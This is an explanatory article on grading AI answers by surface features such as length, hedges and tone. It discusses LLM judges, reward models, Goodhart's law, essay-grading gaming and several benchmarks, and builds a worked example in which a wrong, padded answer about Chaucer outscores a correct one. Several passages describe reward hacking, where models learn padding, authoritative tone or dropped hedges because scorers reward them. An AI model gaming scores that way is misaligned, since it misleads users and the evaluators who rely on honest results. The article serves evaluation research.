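# Scoring AI Answers by Length, Hedging and Tone

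## What surface scoring is, with a small example

Surface scoring means grading an AI system's answers by features that a program can measure without checking whether the answers are right. The simplest feature is length. Others include the number of hedges (words or phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure"), the number of boosters (words that signal certainty, such as "definitely"), the presence of citations, and a friendly tone. Some evaluators score these features on purpose. Others do it unintentionally when they ask a language model to judge quality and its scores partly reflect length.

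The *target quality* is what the evaluator wants to know, usually whether an answer is correct and useful. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. A *surface feature* is a property of an answer that anyone can measure without finding out whether the answer is right, and it becomes a proxy when an evaluator uses it to judge quality. Many proxies are not surface features. For example, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is used as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning. The metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. It is a proxy because reasoning involves more than getting school problems right, but it is not a surface feature because calculating it requires the correct answers.

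### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a written rule. A person decides what to count, and a program counts it. Comet's *Overview* of the metrics in Opik, a tool for testing language models, calls these rules heuristic metrics and recommends them for reproducible checks such as exact matching. A rule is a surface rule when what it counts has no necessary connection with being right, so comparing an answer with a known correct one is not a surface rule.

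An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to grade an answer or to choose between answers. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging (one answer at a time), pairwise judging (pick the better of two) and listwise judging (several at once). The prompt usually asks for overall quality and does not mention length, but length can still affect the judgment. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. This alone does not prove a bias, because a longer summary may also cover more of the article. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, and found almost no preference for length, but it cautions that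 the result rests on one grading rubric and one way of measuring length differences. Evaluators should therefore test whether a particular judge responds to surface features in the setting where they will use it.

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give each answer a number, which developers then use to train or select other models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out how the training goes. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers take a language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then adjust the model so that preferred answers get higher rewards than rejected ones. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

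P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that an annotator prefers the first answer. If the first answer's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measurement.

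In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues give, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and training finds the weights that best account for the annotators' choices. Their running example shows how a surface feature can gain weight. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is correct but is also much longer and includes a caveat. The label records only the preference, not the reason for it, so this pair alone can't show how much correctness, length and caution each contributed. A large dataset can separate them, but only if it contains enough cases where short correct answers were preferred to long wrong ones.

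The annotators may have the same biases as the scorer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists authoritative tone and formatting among the features that a model can learn to produce because they reliably won approval during training. Replacing the human annotators with an LLM judge makes labels cheaper, but the reward model learns the judge's biases instead.

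A *surface scorer* is any scorer whose result depends on surface features, whether through a written rule or a learned habit. A written rule has the advantage that anyone can read it.

### Why evaluators score the surface

The case for surface scoring is practical. A program can count the words in a million answers for almost nothing, whereas human judgement is expensive enough to hold up research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the cost of collecting human preferences as the reason nobody had carefully measured the effect it studied, and used a large reward model in place of people. A written rule is also repeatable, since it gives the same answer the same score every time, while two reasonable annotators may disagree. Surface scoring also needs no reference answer, which matters for requests such as advice or a letter of complaint,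 where no single correct text exists.

Surface features carry some information about quality. A two-word reply to a request for a travel plan is probably bad. Sometimes a surface feature is part of what the user asked for, as with a summary of at most 100 words. But even when a feature often goes with quality, using it as a substitute for quality needs to be justified.

Automated graders first took that step with school essays, in a project that Ellis Page started at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, and a "prox" is something a computer can count to approximate it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The program counted 30 proxes in 272 school essays, and a weighted combination of them correlated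 at 0.71 with the teachers' grades, while essay length alone correlated at 0.32. Page's colleague Jack Hiller also compiled lists of vague and opinionated phrases and found that they went with lower grades, a precursor of today's hedge penalty. Three decades later, Page told Education Week (1995) that the proxes "do a good job". To show what they miss, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three students built BABEL in 2014, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of mostly grammatical nonsense. They submitted its output to e-rater, the grading program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), through a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that 16 of 38 essays got the top score of 6, including one with the clause "student is both inquisitive and tranquil", and that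 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. The lowest score was a 4, and the four essays that got it were the four shortest, at 481 to 536 words. All 38 essays were nonsense, so quality is a poor explanation for the difference in scores.

Current products use the same reasoning. Trustwise, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, defines a metric called Helpfulness on its *Helpfulness* page. Useful information, detailed responses and "unambiguous language" raise the score, and a lack of detail, ambiguity or a refusal to answer lowers it. Trustwise warns that the score does not depend on the user's question, so a response that answers a completely different question may still score highly. The next version of the page rewords the definition but keeps the list and the warning.

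Trustwise's documentation for programmers lists one input for the metric, the text of the response. In the sample, one sentence on how to change a flat tyre scores 58.41. A calculation based only on the response cannot establish that the answer is right, because "Cyril Ramaphosa" is correct for one question and wrong for most others. Trustwise therefore recommends using a second metric, Answer Relevancy, alongside the first. For this metric, a model generates a question that the response would suit, to test whether the response addresses what the user asked. Trustwise's *Answer Relevancy* page states that this does not measure whether the answer is correct. A third Trustwise metric, Faithfulness, compares the response with documents that the evaluator supplies, but does not check that the documents are true. So a detailed, confident, relevant answer that repeats an error from its source could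 satisfy all three definitions.

"Unambiguous language" is the item on the Helpfulness list that needs the most care, because ambiguity is different from uncertainty. "There is a 60% chance of rain" has one clear meaning but expresses a lot of doubt. A scorer that confuses the two will penalize honest doubt as if it were unclear writing. Trustwise's definition doesn't specify whether its metric makes this mistake.

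### A constructed example

The following example is a constructed one, small enough to check by hand. The scorer is a written rule with four lines:

- 1 point for every 10 words, rounded to the nearest point, up to a maximum of 10
- minus 2 points for each hedge
- plus 3 points for each trust phrase, such as "research shows"
- plus 1 point for a cheerful opening

A user asks when and where the poet Geoffrey Chaucer was born. Answer A has 20 words:

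> Geoffrey Chaucer was probably born in the early 1340s, perhaps in London, but no record of his birth has survived.

This is correct, and both hedges are justified. Without a birth record, the date and the place are inferences, and the user can see that from "probably" and "perhaps".

Answer B has 80 words:

> Great question! Research shows that Geoffrey Chaucer was born in Canterbury in 1400. He grew up near the famous cathedral, and the city shaped his imagination from an early age. Research shows that the pilgrims he met there as a boy inspired The Canterbury Tales, which readers around the world still enjoy today. His birthplace and his birth year are easy to remember, and together they explain a great deal about his work, his humour and his love of people.

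This is wrong. Chaucer died in 1400.

Answer C is answer A without "probably" and "perhaps", followed by 60 words that repeat the same points in different words. It is 78 words long.

| Answer | Length | Hedges | Trust phrases | Opening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, suitably cautious | 20 words: +2 | 2: −4 | none: 0 | plain: 0 | −2 |
| B: wrong | 80 words: +8 | none: 0 | 2: +6 | cheerful: +1 | 15 |
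| C: A without its hedges, padded | 78 words: +8 | none: 0 | none: 0 | plain: 0 | 8 |

B beats A by 17 points. Six of them come from length, six from saying "research shows" twice, four from A's hedges and one from "Great question!". Correcting the date and place in B would leave its score at 15, because no line of the rule covers dates or places. Removing the hedge penalty would raise A's score only to 2, and A would still come last.

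Answer C is more instructive because it starts from a good answer. Editing it raised the score by ten points, four for deleting the hedges and six for the padding. The edited answer gives the user no new information, takes longer to read, and states an inference as a fact.

A person who cared about correctness and usefulness would rank the answers A, C, B. The scorer ranks them in exactly the reverse order, B, C, A. The ranking matters more here than the size of any score. Wang and colleagues likewise define a misspecified reward as one that doesn't preserve the true objective's ranking of the answers. Real scorers are rarely this crude, and a developer could tune the four weights until these three answers came out in the right order, but the rule would still not check whether a date is true.

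### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The law describes a proxy that worked and then stopped working, which is a different failure from a proxy that never worked.

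A proxy can be wrong even when nobody is trying to game it. Answer A wasn't written with the scorer in mind, but the scorer still got it wrong because the rule treats every hedge as a defect, and A's hedges were accurate. The scorer lacks what researchers call *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. Evaluators often take construct validity for granted. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

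A proxy can also start out sound and fail because someone optimises it. Essay length was a fair clue to quality among Page's students, who were just writing essays, but it stopped being one when BABEL generated long essays without meaning. Answer C is an example of this second kind of failure, since anyone who knows the formula can turn A into C in a minute. A developer can cause the same failure unintentionally by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or by training a model on the score. Gao and colleagues showed this in a controlled experiment. They treated a large reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell.

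Testing a scorer on ordinary answers can reveal the first failure but can easily miss the second, because the proxy still works on ordinary answers. Repairs have a similar limit. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described a detector they built for ETS that told BABEL's essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human graders had already marked all 76 as unscorable or given them the lowest score. That is hard to fault as a fix for BABEL, but Perelman replied that no student could have used BABEL in an exam room anyway, and that students could still learn to pad their essays and memorise rare words. He also reported that a newer e-rater gave BABEL's essays lower scores on most of the tasks but still rated them moderate to high, with about three quarters of the 20,000 nonsense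 essays getting a 5 out of 6 on a test for prospective teachers. Cahill and colleagues themselves called BABEL just one type of gaming strategy, and wrote that developers depend to some extent on outsiders to find weaknesses they have not thought of.

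## Scoring by length

Length is the easiest surface feature to count and to change. It can be informative, because an answer that stops too early leaves out something the user needs. But filler also makes an answer longer, and a word count doesn't distinguish it from necessary explanation.

The question about Chaucer's birth shows why. If answer A stopped after the date, it would be nine words long: "Geoffrey Chaucer was probably born in the early 1340s". The other eleven words give his probable birthplace and the reason the answer is uncertain. The length line of the constructed scorer adds one point for those eleven words and six for the padding in answer C, which contains no useful information.

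Changing the weight on length does not solve the problem. If extra words add points, padding raises an answer's score, and if they lose points, so does deleting the second half of a good answer. Setting an ideal length, such as 100 words, also fails because the right length depends on the question, and a plan for a trip to a capital city needs more words than the city's name.

*Length bias* means scoring an answer higher or lower for its length when its content is no better or worse. Researchers can rarely detect it in ordinary data, because longer answers often do contain more, as the longer article summaries may have. To separate the two, they build pairs of answers in which they know what the extra words add.

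### Padded pairs and truncated pairs

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built two sets of answer pairs and gave them to five LLM judges. Each of the 50 padded pairs contains a short answer and a longer version of it, which a language model wrote by adding elaboration but no new facts, so the right verdict is a tie. The short answers average 64 words and the longer versions 178, and the questions cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, general knowledge and instruction following. Each of the 25 truncated pairs contains a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy that a program cut to about 40% of that length at the end of a sentence. The right verdict for these pairs is the full answer.

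An evaluator needs both truncated and padded pairs. A judge that only counted words would get every truncated pair right, since the full answer is always longer, but it would also pick the padded answer every time, while a careful reader would call a tie or prefer the shorter version. A judge that chose at random would look unbiased on padded pairs, but it would often fail to pick the full answer in truncated pairs.

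Soumik measured bias on the padded pairs as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1, and one that chose each equally often would score 0.

| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt | Padded pairs, elaborate prompt | Truncated pairs, plain prompt: chose the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
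| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to favour the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer. All five nearly always chose the full answer over the truncated one. Soumik concludes that all five can recognise a complete answer, but the evidence is stronger for Claude and GPT-4o. They did not favour longer answers on the padded pairs, so length cannot explain why they chose the full answers. Llama and the Gemini models did favour longer answers, and that preference alone could have produced much of their success on the truncated pairs.

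The numbers are rough. With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts, which may well be chance. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to compare the answers' actual lengths instead of relying on the labels. Some readers might also find a fuller explanation more useful even when it contains no new facts. The judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the design.

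The prompt mattered as much as the judge. The elaborate prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on five criteria, and Soumik ran it twice on each pair, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. With this prompt, all five judges tended to favour the longer answer. Asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning without any criteria had almost the same effect (+0.26), so the inclusion of completeness among the criteria does not seem to explain the change. The elaborate prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, and Llama's from 65% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a judge agree with people more often and also favour longer answers more, possibly because the people favoured them too.

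A judge that favours longer answers can still rank systems much as people do. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested models that listen to two spoken answers and choose the better one. On pairs that people had rated as ties, every model tended to choose the longer answer. Yet GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues say this is because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. An evaluator who compares a system that gives long answers with one that gives short answers cannot assume the bias will favour neither, which is why some benchmarks report win rates that control for length.

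### A bias that changed sign

Reward models can be biased toward longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Math suits this test because a solution can be correct whether it is short or long. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times longer with the same final answer, which raised its average length to 477 words.

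Each reward model was tested on two comparisons per problem. One paired a short correct solution with an incorrect one, and the other paired a long correct solution with the same incorrect one. A model that scores correctness should do equally well on both. Fein and colleagues do not require a reward model to ignore length. It may reasonably score a short correct solution above a long correct one, but it should not score a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one is long.

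The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model gave the correct solution the higher reward. The last two columns show the results after the researchers removed a "length direction" from the model.

| Reward model | Short correct | Long correct | Short correct, after removal | Long correct, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
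| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, scored 49.5% when the correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length, which is no better than guessing. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was the longer one. A benchmark whose correct answers happen to be longer could therefore make DeBERTa look like a competent judge of mathematics.

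The four newer models were much better at the mathematics, but all four did worse when the correct solution was long. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell by 25 points, to little better than guessing. The developers of all four models had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. A developer who tests only for that preference would miss the problem.

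Removing the length direction works as follows. A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the reward from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for long correct solutions and for short correct solutions, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that points from short to long. For any new answer with representation h, they replaced h with

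h′ = h − (p · h) p

and calculated the reward from h′. The subtraction takes out whatever part of the representation lies along p and leaves the rest alone.

Removing the length direction lowered DeBERTa's score on long solutions to 46.6%, about the same as on short ones, which indicates that its apparent skill came from length. Removing it raised the newer models' scores on long solutions by 2 to 19 points and hardly changed their scores on short ones. The smallest gain, for Skywork-Llama-8B, was not statistically significant. The direction may capture more than length, because it reflects every difference between the original and rewritten solutions, including the rewriting model's style.

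In the same study, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench2, a general test set for reward models (a correlation of 0.27), but gave long solutions lower rewards on the controlled pairs. These results can both be true if the longer answers in the general test set were often better. An evaluator who saw only the positive correlation might be misled into adding a length penalty to a model that already penalised length.

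Fein and colleagues also measured how the bias affects accuracy in normal use. They generated 64 solutions to each GSM8K question and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-n. Removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain was small because length had little influence on the rewards in this setting. The average correlation between length and reward among solutions to the same question had a magnitude of only 0.08. The large effects in the table come from solutions that a model had deliberately lengthened. A system would also produce such solutions if it learned that longer answers earn higher rewards.

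An older reward model may score long answers higher because the people who labelled its training data preferred them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gave people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence the *calibration gap*. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described a general tendency to overestimate the accuracy of language models. The experiment shows that a reader's confidence in a long explanation is poor evidence that the answer is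 right. It does not show that annotators reward length, because it measured confidence rather than preference. Length can have a large effect on training. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a reward based only on length reproduced much of the gain from a learned reward model.

### Length inside other metrics

Some metrics depend on length even though nobody designed them to measure it. The clearest case is word overlap. ROUGE-L, a metric that researchers first developed for summaries, compares an answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form the score is

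ROUGE-L = 2m / (a + r)

where m is the number of words in that shared sequence, a is the number of words in the answer and r is the number in the reference. Because a is in the denominator, every word that does not match the reference lowers the score, whether or not it is true.

Suppose the question is who wrote *1984* and the reference answer is "George Orwell". The answer "The English novelist George Orwell wrote 1984, which came out in 1949" has 12 words, two of which match the reference in sequence, so its ROUGE-L score is 4/14, or 0.29. The answer "George Eliot" scores 2/4, or 0.5. Researchers who use ROUGE-L to label answers often treat anything below 0.3 as false. With that threshold, they would label the correct sentence false and "George Eliot" correct.

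This matters for research on hallucination detectors, programs that estimate whether a model's answer is false without access to the right answer. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many studies have used ROUGE-L to label them. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Progress* that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below the 0.3 ROUGE-L threshold, and so were labelled false, whether or not they were accurate. A detector that responds to length will therefore seem to detect falsehood.

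Janiak and colleagues compared two sets of labels marking answers as correct or false, one from ROUGE-L and one from an LLM judge that agreed much better with human annotators. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One detector uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words. It scored 0.85 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the judge's on Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches. The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. The AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on the same questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

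They then tried detectors that use only length. The best simple version generates ten answers to a question and takes their average length, on the theory that a model's answers run longer when they are unreliable. With the LLM judge's labels, this rule scored 0.71 on Mistral's answers and beat four of the five more complex detectors. On answers by Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.72 but beat only one of the five. One of the complex methods, Eigenscore, measures how consistent the model's internal representations are across several answers, but its scores correlated with length at more than 0.8 for both models, so much of what it detected may have been length.

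Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found less support for length as a detector in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They tested eight methods of estimating a model's uncertainty on four models and four sets of questions. Simple length rules did well when word overlap determined which answers counted as correct, but came last when an LLM judge did. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Santilli and colleagues measured the length of the answer itself, without averaging over ten attempts, and that version also came last in Janiak and colleagues' results for Llama. Wrong answers were often longer in these experiments, but how much longer depended on the model and the questions, so a length rule that works on one set may fail on another.

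Santilli and colleagues also explain mathematically why the choice of labels matters so much. If the labels contain random errors, every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 and no detector gains an unfair advantage. If the errors depend on length and a detector's scores do too, agreeing with the errors raises that detector's AUROC. Many detectors depend on length by construction. One common method multiplies together the probabilities the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer would score 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer would look much less certain even though its tokens were just as probable.

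Some translation metrics give longer passages lower scores even when the quality is the same. Zhang and colleagues tested six quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without comparing it with a human reference translation. In their first experiment, they took error-free professional translations into ten languages and scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments, and so on up to five. All six metrics gave lower scores to the five-segment passages in every language. MetricX-24, for example, took off between 4 and 8 points out of 100, which is what the standard human marking scheme takes off for one or two minor errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to be explained by small slips the professionals missed, though a longer passage does offer more chances for them.

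The second experiment held the content constant and varied the wording. It used 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text, one longer than the other. Two professional annotators had independently judged the translations in each pair equal in quality. The metrics no longer agreed. Those trained on human ratings tended to score the shorter translation higher. MetricX-24 did so in 56% of pairs translated out of English and 52% of pairs translated into it. Two LLM judges were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the longer translation higher in nearly 60% of pairs. A metric's response to added correct content does not predict its response to extra words that express the same content.

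Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer answer in Soumik's padded pairs, but took off up to 8.6 points for extra correct text in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment. Its task in that experiment was to list errors, which gives a longer passage more places to lose marks. Length bias therefore depends on the judge, the task and the prompt, so a result from one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another.

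For MetricX-24, Zhang and colleagues traced the penalty to the training data, which contained few long translations without errors. The metric had learned that long texts usually contain errors, which was true of the training data but biased its scores for long texts without errors. Larger versions showed no consistent improvement, but training the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty.

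### Shorter is better

Since so many scorers reward length, an evaluator might decide to reward brevity. Long answers take longer to read, and most providers charge by the token. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason that concerns accuracy, citing an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4, as a judge, favoured long answers even when they were wrong and a short one was right.

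Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a benchmark that measures how much a model writes beyond what the user needs. It has 304 prompts of three kinds: inputs too vague to answer, such as a row of punctuation marks or the word "help"; factual questions with a short, fixed answer; and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt the researchers wrote a *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. The score for a prompt is the number of extra characters:

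YapScore = max(0, length of reply − length of minimal sufficient answer)

For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the minimal sufficient answer is "Jupiter", which has seven characters. The reply "Jupiter is the largest planet." has 30, so its YapScore is 23. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median YapScores for the three kinds of prompt, and a lower score is better.

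GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had the best YapIndex of the 76 models, at 22.7. The much more capable GPT-5.2 came ninth with 86.8. GPT-5.2's median excess was 21 characters on code, about 50 on factual questions and 190 on vague inputs, where it tended to offer help at length when a short request for clarification would have scored better. The ranking is informative about verbosity but would be absurd as a measure of quality, and Borisov and colleagues do not present it as one. They designed YapBench to measure verbosity separately from correctness.

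The benchmark does not check whether replies are correct because, Borisov and colleagues argue, nearly any modern model can answer these prompts. That is reasonable for a question like which planet is the largest, but it means the formula works only where correctness is not in doubt. The wrong answer "Saturn" has six characters and gets a perfect score of 0, and so does an empty reply. A developer who selected or trained models on YapScore alone would therefore reward empty replies.

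The method also assumes that each prompt has one minimal sufficient answer that suits every typical user, and that anything beyond it is waste. Borisov and colleagues reworded or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing, and they acknowledge that some subjectivity remains because there is no universal standard for length. Extra text can be useful even on simple prompts. For example, the method would count a warning that a command will overwrite a file as excess, although a beginner might need the warning more than the command. The researchers plan to add control tasks where detail helps, so that the benchmark does not reward a model for being terse everywhere.

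YapBench is defensible because its choice of prompts is narrow. It compares each reply with a standard written for that prompt, which a plain word count cannot do, and it leaves out questions without a short, stable answer. The question about Chaucer's birth has no such answer, and a rule that rewards brevity would favour deleting answer A's two justified hedges to save 17 characters.

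## Penalising hedging

A scorer can also deduct points for hedges directly, as the constructed scorer does at two points per hedge. The scoring program must then recognise hedges, which is harder than counting words.

### Counting hedges

The simplest method is a word list, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published one with its matching rules. They used it to describe how confidently language models explained their verdicts on personal disputes from Reddit, not to grade the explanations. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", plus any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score, called net stance, is a rate per 100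 words:

net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words

Answer A about Chaucer has two hedges, no boosters and 20 words, so its net stance is −10. Padding it to 80 words while keeping both hedges would raise its net stance to −2.5. A scorer that penalised hedges using this measure would therefore also reward padding.

To reduce false matches, the program counts only whole words, so "maybe" does not also count as "may". It also ignores a match if any of the three words before it is a negation such as "not", "no" or "never", so "not clearly" does not count as a booster. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" off their list of hedges, though a broader list might include them. They read 200 uses of these words and found that none expressed uncertainty. Most were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable".

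The program still makes mistakes. The sentences below are constructed, and each could appear in a longer answer.

| Sentence | Hedges counted | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The war in Europe ended in May 1945. | 1 | Matching ignores capital letters, so the month counts as "may". |
| The lease says "the tenant may keep one cat". | 1 | The word is in a quotation, where it gives permission. |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia, though you may have expected Sydney. | 1 | The hedge is on a side remark about the reader. |
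| I'm not sure, perhaps London. | 0 | "Not" cancels "perhaps", and "not sure" is not on the list. |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept quotations in because they were rare in the explanations and made little difference to the averages. They acknowledge that their list of hedges only partly captures multi-word phrases, such as "I'm not entirely sure", and may not suit other subjects. Someone scoring answers about contracts or history would find many more quotations, and more mentions of the month of May, which could be miscounted as the hedge "may".

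An evaluator can instead ask a language model to rate how decisive a text sounds. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the ratings of eight models with average human ratings of 800 texts. The correlations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.68, so its ratings account for a little under half of the variation in the human ones. It did better on stock phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave sentences containing "likely" an average of 0.71, close to the median probability of 0.70 that people attach to the word. Whole texts are probably harder because they mix hedges, boosters and plain statements.

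Both methods measure how confident an answer sounds. Neither measures how confident it ought to sound.

### How LLM judges treat hedged answers

A judge can penalise hedges even when its prompt does not mention them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that measures this with 2,000 question-answering and 823 instruction-following items.

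For the question-answering items, the researchers took answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to trivia and search questions, and that human annotators had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a hedge to one copy of each answer and a booster to another, under instructions not to change the meaning. The researchers drew these phrases from the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models produce most often. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to mark that version correct or incorrect. All three versions made the same claim, so they should have received the same verdict.

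The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | With booster | With hedge | Wrong answers rejected: plain | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
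| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers once they contained a hedge. It also rejected far more of the wrong ones, but only because it was rejecting more of everything. On a test set made up of wrong answers, its dislike of hedges would have looked like skill. GPT-4o, the newest of the five judges, lost 19 points on right answers, while GPT-4-turbo barely moved. (The GPT-4-turbo figures combine the paper's separate results for its two question sets. Its main table appears to have swapped this judge's columns for right and wrong answers, which would explain why the paper describes GPT-4-turbo as preferring answers with hedges and boosters.)

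Some of the added phrases are stronger than a typical hedge. "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" make up about 11% of the hedges, and a strict marker could reasonably reject an answer that begins with either. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up another 10%. Rejecting every answer that contains one of these three phrases, while ignoring all the other hedges, would account for all of GPT-4o's drop but less than half of Llama-3-8B's.

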